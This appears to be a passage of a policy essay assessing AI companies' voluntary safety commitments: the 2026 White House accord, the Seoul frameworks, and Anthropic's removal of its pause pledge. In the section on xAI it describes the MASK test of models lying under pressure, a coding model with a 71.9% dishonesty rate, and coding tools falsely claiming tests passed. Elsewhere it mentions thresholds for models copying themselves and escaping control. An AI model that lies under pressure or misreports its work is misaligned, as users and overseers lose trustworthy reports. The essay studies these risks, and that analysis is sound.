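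Each signatory can also choose its own auditor, which the Brennan Center's common fund would avoid. The four layers do not require the auditor to be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the four layers do not require anyone to publish them or send them to the government. A researcher repeating Wang and colleagues' study on the accord would therefore again depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

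### The accord's first deadlines

The companies signed without agreeing any dates. On 3 December 2026 members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of all six (the White House listed Elon Musk's company as SpaceX rather than xAI) and set the first ones. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the deadlines cover four central goals of a "nonbinding" accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the details from the White House's statement:

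- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates are an improvement on 2023. Within about two months of the signing, officials had called the companies back and given them deadlines that outsiders can hold them to. If companies report more readily when someone powerful asks, as their replies to Warner suggest, regular meetings with the task force could be useful even without penalties. That depends on whether the task force keeps asking and tells the public what it hears.

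The deadlines demand fairly little. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor hasn't tested anything yet. The board committee might then review compliance at the end of January, before the auditor has finished any work and on the same day the minimum standards fall due. The promise about the committee also has the weakest wording, because a company that aims to hold a meeting but fails to do so has arguably still kept it.

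The White House's statement set out future steps, so it does not show how much each company had already done by early December. Some may have had parts of the system in place for years. OpenAI, for example, had formed a Safety and Security Committee by the end of 2024. If a signatory can satisfy a layer of the accord with a body it already had, meeting the deadline will not show that the accord made the company more careful.

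## The Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Four more companies joined later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, whereas the White House commitments had no deadline. The signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

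### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company's framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. It also had to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

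This is a pause pledge, and companies that had never made one before signed it. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates among the signatories.

How strict the pledge is depends on the thresholds, and each company chooses its own. Companies are supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds. The company also decides whether a model has reached one. It could therefore keep the pledge by setting thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. The text offers some protection against this, because companies must explain how they chose their thresholds and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one.

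The Seoul commitments let companies change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. This permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise to stop, so a company could argue that it may drop that promise as long as it explains why. But a company that weakens its framework without giving reasons has arguably breached the commitments, even if it was free to make the change. xAI weakened its framework this way in August 2025, when it made outside testing optional without explanation.

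### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, keeps a list of the frameworks. The table combines the December 2025 version of that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with an earlier one. Asterisks mark the four companies that joined after the summit.

| Result by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework by about the February 2025 deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
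| Framework later | NVIDIA*, xAI |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI*, Inflection, MiniMax*, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the 16 original signatories published their safety frameworks roughly on time. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul, so this part of the promise required little of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the deadline, which suggests that the promise, or at least its date, influenced them.

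Publishing a framework was only part of the commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, checked the frameworks against the Seoul text just after the deadline. It concluded that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment, including Meta, which had published a framework. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

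The companies that published nothing had promised a framework by a certain date. Some of them might say that they do not build frontier models. The Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer that has fallen behind may have nothing to test. IBM and Samsung did publish documents, but IBM's only summarizes its existing practices, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on its devices.

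xAI was late rather than absent. In February 2025 it published a draft that, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, consisted largely of placeholders. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version appeared on 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

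The delay mattered because xAI kept releasing models before it had finished its framework, which is supposed to help the company decide whether to release them. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out the missing documentation.

### Google's late model card

Companies show that they have followed their frameworks mainly through model cards, which describe a model and report its test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. It said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card 22 days later, on 16 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the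 Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

The Seoul text partly supports each side. It requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but it sets no deadline for publishing the results after a release. If Google did test the model before releasing it, it kept the more important promise and was late only in letting others check.

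Google's explanation is less convincing than that defence. The Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases, and labelling a model experimental does not make it any less harmful. If a company can postpone its model card this way, it can decide when its duty to be transparent begins. A three-week delay does little damage if the model turns out to be safe, but outsiders need the test results most when the model is unsafe.

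A similar dispute followed in February 2026. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, who describes the project's work, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety tests and the results supported the launch.

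Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The timing is consistent with that but does not prove it. Even on Google's account, a score had more than doubled, which should count as a material increase in performance. Google may well have kept its promise to test, but it initially defended itself by giving more weight to the underlying model's name than to what the updated system could do.

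### xAI's rule on lying

The final framework xAI (2025) published on 20 August set an unusually clear threshold. xAI would deploy a system only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Suppose a model correctly says, when asked neutrally, that a company lost its customers' data, but denies the loss when told to write as the company's spokesman. The second answer counts as a lie because it contradicts the first.

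The threshold is lenient, since a model that lies 49% of the time would pass, but unlike most companies' thresholds, it is numerical.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

The argument for exempting coding models has some merit, because MASK tests what a model says in conversation, and programmers do not usually ask a coding tool to act as a spokesman. xAI could also point to cautious wording elsewhere in the framework, which describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". But the sentence that sets the limit contains neither "may" nor an exception for coding models. The limit's purpose also counts against an exception. xAI placed the limit under the risk of losing control of AI systems, and explained that a tendency to deceive could increase that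 risk. Gallagher argues that the risk is greater with a coding model, which can act on a user's computer as well as talk. A coding tool that falsely reports that its code has passed every test could do more damage than a chatbot that tells a similar lie.

The two publications came so close together that xAI may already have known the model's score when it announced the rule. Perhaps it had meant the rule only for general-purpose assistants and drafted it badly. If so, it could easily have corrected the mistake in its next version, issued on 30 December (xAI, 2025), but that version kept the same limit in the same words, again without an exception for coding models. A reader of the December text would still think that a model like Grok Code Fast 1 could not be released.

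This is a reinterpretation, and it did more harm than a delay. After xAI finally published its framework, the lateness was over. After it exempted a coding model, every other numerical limit in the framework became less certain, because nobody outside the company could know which products xAI would decide to leave out. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this the model's honesty rate, but her comparison with the threshold makes sense only if she means dishonesty.)

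### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

These disputes concern individual models, whereas Stelling and colleagues examined what all 12 published frameworks committed companies to do. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how companies manage AI risks. The team drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

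For each criterion, a framework received a score from 0% to 100% based on how fully its text addressed the matter. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is aspirational, since it is based on practices that nuclear and aviation companies took decades to develop. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting provisions that others have already written.

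The thresholds were especially weak. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Such thresholds fall short of the Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If every company accepts any risk that adds little to what its rivals have already created, one careless release raises the amount of risk all the others may take.

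Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audits of their risk management, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The study also compares successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the August version removed. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The timing looks bad, though the February document was only a draft and the final version added numerical limits. These were the MASK rule and a requirement that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But both limits measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, and neither covers hacking. For hacking, xAI relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests,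 and cited outside tests that found them less skilled than a human professional.

Google DeepMind's record is more mixed. Stelling and colleagues criticize its framework for wording that leaves the company discretion, such as a statement that safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". By Zhu's count, however, most changes to existing text in the company's latest revision did not weaken it.

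The study's main limitation, which it shares with Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, is that it scores what companies say rather than what they do. xAI received 50% for the example its leaders set, partly because its framework states that the company "seriously considers safety and security". Naver received 50% for board oversight because its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee, regardless of whether either has ever overruled anyone. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite Grok 4 as a case in which a company didn't do what its framework described.

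They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. A company advised by the people who set the test has an advantage over one that is not. This does not make G42's score wrong, and they published their reasoning for all 780 scores so that others could check it.

### The Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess what companies do as well as what they write. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from published documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. It covered 37 indicators in six areas, from a company's testing to its treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own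 weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

The table shows the results alongside those of Stelling and colleagues, who did not score four of the companies because those companies had no framework.

| Company | Index: overall grade | Index: safety frameworks | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
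| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | – |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | – |
| Mistral | F | F | – |

The index and the SaferAI study rank the frameworks of the five companies they both cover in nearly the same order. This is only modest confirmation, because both divide the subject into the same four parts. According to the index, neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a framework two years after signing the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had never signed, had none either.

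xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and they called the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding", which fairly describes what happened to the MASK rule.

The index's most important finding for the Seoul commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge, while OpenAI added a clause about competitors. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do. The four companies can still cite its permission to change their approaches, but if they do, the pledge protects the public much less than it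 appeared to in 2024.

### Objections to the index

Critics can reasonably question the reviewers' impartiality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had warned of "big, flashing red warning lights" at a United Nations conference that week. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release for the previous edition, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the most worried reviewers gave the lowest grades.

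Some of the difference between the top and the bottom of the table may reflect cooperation with the institute rather than safety. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, itself one of the institute's projects, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and three of those four received an F. But these are two of 37 indicators, and both belong to the area on information sharing, so they are unlikely to explain why xAI and Mistral also failed in most of the other areas.

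The reviewers' opinions probably affected the harshness of the grades more than the ranking of the companies. A less worried panel might have given Anthropic a B+ instead of a C+, but it would have read the same documents. The finding about pause pledges depends even less on the panel, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

Mistral objected to the index's method, telling Axios that it penalizes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said that its customers decide how to adapt its models and can build in the safety controls they need, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. The complaint about open-weight models is fair for some indicators, such as protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, because a company that releases its weights gives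 up most of its control over that. But releasing weights does not explain why Mistral failed to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, since Meta had also released open-weight models and published its framework on time. Arguably, it is more important to assess a model before release if its weights will be public, because the developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

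A company can also change its public text without changing its practice. A company that has deleted its pause pledge can still pause, and several developers did halt training or hold back models in 2026. A deleted pledge is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do in an emergency. It does make a pause harder for others to demand, because an employee or official who wants the company to stop can no longer cite its own rule.

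## Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with how OpenAI was releasing and selling its models. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The framework centred on a promise to stop training more capable models whenever Anthropic's safeguards fell behind. The promise survived three revisions. Anthropic removed it in the fourth, in February 2026, and listed on the stock market nine months later.

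### What the 2023 policy required

Anthropic (2023) based its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with stricter safeguards than the one before. Its models at the time, such as Claude 2, were at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it completed half the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

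ASL-3 required separate safeguards for training and release. To keep training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and other attackers without a state's resources were unlikely to steal them. Otherwise, it had to stop training. Before Anthropic could release the model, experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. If only the release safeguards were missing, Anthropic could keep training the model but not release it.

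Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to leave a sixfold margin between the first warning and the point of real danger. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would give a warning from 100 units. A model that passed at 99 units would have its next test by 396, when it should still be safe.

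If a test triggered a warning, Anthropic would pause training unless the next level's security was already in place. It would then check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a better test and continue training once its board approved the change. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", during which customers would keep the models they already had. This made the pledge more believable, since a company that can't afford to pause probably won't. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out the most obvious excuse, that other companies' models were dangerous too.

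Anthropic could get out of the promise in two ways. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, it might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. More importantly, its board could change the policy at any time without the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect most of the directors, though it had to consult the trust first.

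### How the wording changed

The table shows how the promise changed, using short quotations from the main versions.

| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Rivals' dangerous models do "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous |
| October 2024 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
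| May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | No change listed |
| February 2026 | If in the lead, delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | On the strictest safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

Some of the changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) look like ordinary learning from experience. The company had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, so it switched to every six months. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. It also allowed temporary safeguards in place of the full ASL-3 ones, provided they gave the same level of assurance.

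The change that most affected the pledge was in a footnote. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In the 2023 footnote, Anthropic had rejected much the same excuse.

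Anthropic's 2024 changelog described eleven notable changes but not this one. It said the company was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The changelog also did not mention that Anthropic had dropped its promise to arrange its finances for a pause. Anthropic had therefore quietly weakened the pledge 16 months before openly removing it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the footnote made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

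### The changes before Claude Opus 4

The pledge came closest to being tested in the spring of 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated 31 March, added new thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. When Anthropic first announced the policy, it had said it would write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. It now argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and this time the changelog recorded the change. Dropping the promise meant that Anthropic could move to ASL-3 with the ASL-4 safeguards largely unwritten. In 2026, the company gave the difficulty of those safeguards as a reason for removing the pledge.

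Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed on 14 May and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. Anthropic explained that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking the model than by getting a stolen copy.

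Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. Anthropic says that the safeguards were ready when it needed them and that the condition for a pause was never met.

Whether that is right depends on what the security standard required before 14 May. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, he says some colleagues thought the standard meant that even technical staff with authorized access to the weights should be unable to steal them, but others disagreed. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. If those colleagues were right, the October 2024 text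 would probably have required an equally protective stopgap or a pause in training more capable models. Anthropic changed the standard instead. Outsiders can't tell which reading was correct, and as Rost observed of this revision, nobody outside the company could demand a fuller justification.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry also make a strong argument that these teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.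 That would probably require security good enough to keep out state-backed hackers, which Anthropic no longer promises on its own.

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. One is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including misconduct by employees and AI systems. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and will grade its own progress. It says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

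Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why the benefits justify continuing. The reports cover the models it has released and any it uses only internally but considers significantly riskier. If the company relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk its rivals already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust a veto that it did not have over changes to the policy.

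Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it can compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic decides whether it can. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its current models did not yet require such a review but that it was already running trials.

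A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their standard.

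Neither provision covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or too secretive to assess. Safeguards are most likely to suffer in that situation, which is also the one Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. The remaining promise therefore applies mainly when the company would give up little by keeping it. A third provision commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but doesn't necessarily require it to delay a model until it has.

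Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by 2 April, less than six weeks after the change.

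### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic's main argument is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses the ability to do useful safety research and influence the industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported the remark. Kaplan denied that the new policy was a U-turn.

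A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into restraining all AI companies. Anthropic had hoped for something like this in 2023, when it expected dangerous abilities to be obvious once they arrived. But its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, and the tests don't show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Karnofsky fears that a company that halted on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

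The stronger safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He thinks the company could plausibly meet the requirements in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models in ways that would slow it just as much.

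Karnofsky argues that the pledge put pressure on Anthropic's own assessment of risk. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pause, everyone involved had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He also thinks that rigid rules misdirect effort. He says Anthropic concentrated on protecting model weights and may have neglected many smaller security improvements.

He does credit the old policy with a partial success. Because Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard, its researchers built classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Many teams worked together to put them into use. He doubts that the company would have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the goal was worth the effort. He concludes from the policy's mixed record that a commitment works best when its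 target is ambitious but achievable. The pledge seems to have changed the company's behaviour while the required safeguards were achievable, and Anthropic removed it when it expected that the next ones would not be.

### Does a lone pause defeat itself?

The argument is sound only if the pause makes other developers considerably more dangerous. Suppose three companies each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 3%. If one stops, the total falls to about 2%. The pause would backfire only if the combined risk from the other two then rose by more than one percentage point, because they moved faster, became less careful or lost the benefit of the first company's safety research. This could happen, but in its policy Anthropic gives no estimate of the effect and acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

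A pause in training is also less drastic than leaving the market. Under the 2023 plan, Anthropic would have continued selling its existing models, so it would have had revenue and could have kept studying how to make them safe. It would have fallen behind gradually, and the harm would have depended on how long the pause lasted. A few months might have been tolerable. Karnofsky's argument is strongest against a pause of several years.

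In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that no developer is cautious by nature, so a company that accelerates to keep up with a reckless rival should no longer be called the cautious one. The argument that a careful company must stay in front is weaker if it has to become less careful to stay there. Every developer can also apply the same reasoning to its rivals. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, describes the result in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which in turn encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

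Anthropic says its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, which suggests that its rivals respond to what it does. A weaker commitment might spread in the same way, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse. However, the new policy can't explain the retreats at Google and OpenAI, because both had already introduced conditions about competitors in 2025.

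None of this proves that Anthropic should have kept the pledge unchanged. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise it would not have kept. But they list other promises it could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. Anthropic could also have eased the pressure on its risk assessments by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It says no well-established organisations exist to review its Risk Reports, but a firm promise to use such an organisation would have given someone a reason to create one.

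### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky argues that the policy was never meant to bring about a large voluntary pause. METR's original 2023 proposal recommended an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, and he had always expected the first version to change dramatically. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

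One of the LessWrong critics says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that he should hold it to account. Another says people relied on the pledge when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The 2023 text supports the critics. In it, Anthropic committed directly to pausing, told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, and reserved a substantial loosening for an extreme emergency. Anthropic also said clearly that the policy could change, but a reader could reasonably have taken this to mean adding new tests and safety levels rather than removing the pause.

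Anthropic was much more open about the change in 2026 than it had been in 2024. It published its reasons with the new policy, and Karnofsky answered critics in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the loss of firm commitments but argues that breaking them officially shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. But the company's announcement never uses the word "pause" and says Anthropic is adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Karnofsky identified the move away from pausing as the biggest change, but only in a separate post.

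The change was partly a correction, because the old thresholds were hard to apply and Anthropic had promised safeguards that it did not know how to build. But before its models reached the harder thresholds, the company gave up its duty to stop. The public now has less assurance that Anthropic will halt in a dangerous race, so for the public the change is a retreat, even if the company's reasons were sincere.

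### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, a short public letter with at least 80 signatories. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that Anthropic warns that AI capable of improving itself "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that serve its interests.

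Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, examines the letter's charges and lists its signatories, who include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. People who want to slow AI down, such as Max Tegmark, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns to speed it up. This range suggests that the complaint about hypocrisy doesn't depend on one view of AI risk. The letter is weaker evidence about safety, because it reports no tests of Anthropic's models and one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

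The specific retreats that the center alleges are these:

- **The pause pledge.** Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment in February 2026. This is accurate.
- **State laws.** The center says that Anthropic resisted SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and New York's RAISE Act, as well as a bill called the AEGIS Act. On SB 1047, Anthropic proposed amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without formally endorsing the bill. The governor vetoed it in 2024.
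- **Federal law.** The center says that Anthropic argued in private for federal rules to override state ones. Outsiders have no easy way to check this.

Anthropic also publicly supported SB 53, the California transparency law passed in 2025. The center replies that the company backs rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans. SB 53 fits that description, since Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years.

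Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, so its best defence is the one it made in February. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, found the letter too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that some organisations agreed in private but feared losing funding or damaging relationships if they signed. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had earlier made a different criticism. She never thought the old policy protected people well. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that the policy focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms, and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

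### What the timing can show

The listing raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint. The company's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. A company that uses that cycle to sell shares has an obvious reason to avoid being bound by a promise to interrupt it. One LessWrong commenter also pointed out that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stood to become a billionaire when the company listed, as did Karnofsky through his marriage.

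But the order of events does not show that the listing caused the change. Anthropic had added the footnote about competitors two years before it listed, and Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy for about a year before February 2026. That month the company also refused a Pentagon demand to lift limits on military use, which is hard to explain if it was simply removing every obstacle to revenue. People with a personal stake in the outcome have a reason to find an argument convincing, but the argument may still be right.

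Commercial pressure in a broader sense almost certainly contributed. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Competition could have mattered because Anthropic would lose its influence over safety if it paused, or because it would lose customers and investors. Either reason would have led to the same decision, so the dates cannot distinguish between them, though board minutes or correspondence with investors might.

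Anthropic's lobbying is a better test of whether it removed the pledge because no company can safely pause alone. If that was the reason, it should want a law that can make all of them pause. Williams and Freund make this point, and find that Anthropic has done less to secure stronger regulation than its own reasoning calls for. Its support for SB 53 does little to settle the question, because that law requires companies to publish their frameworks but doesn't stop them from racing.

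## OpenAI's promises on computing power, competitors and control

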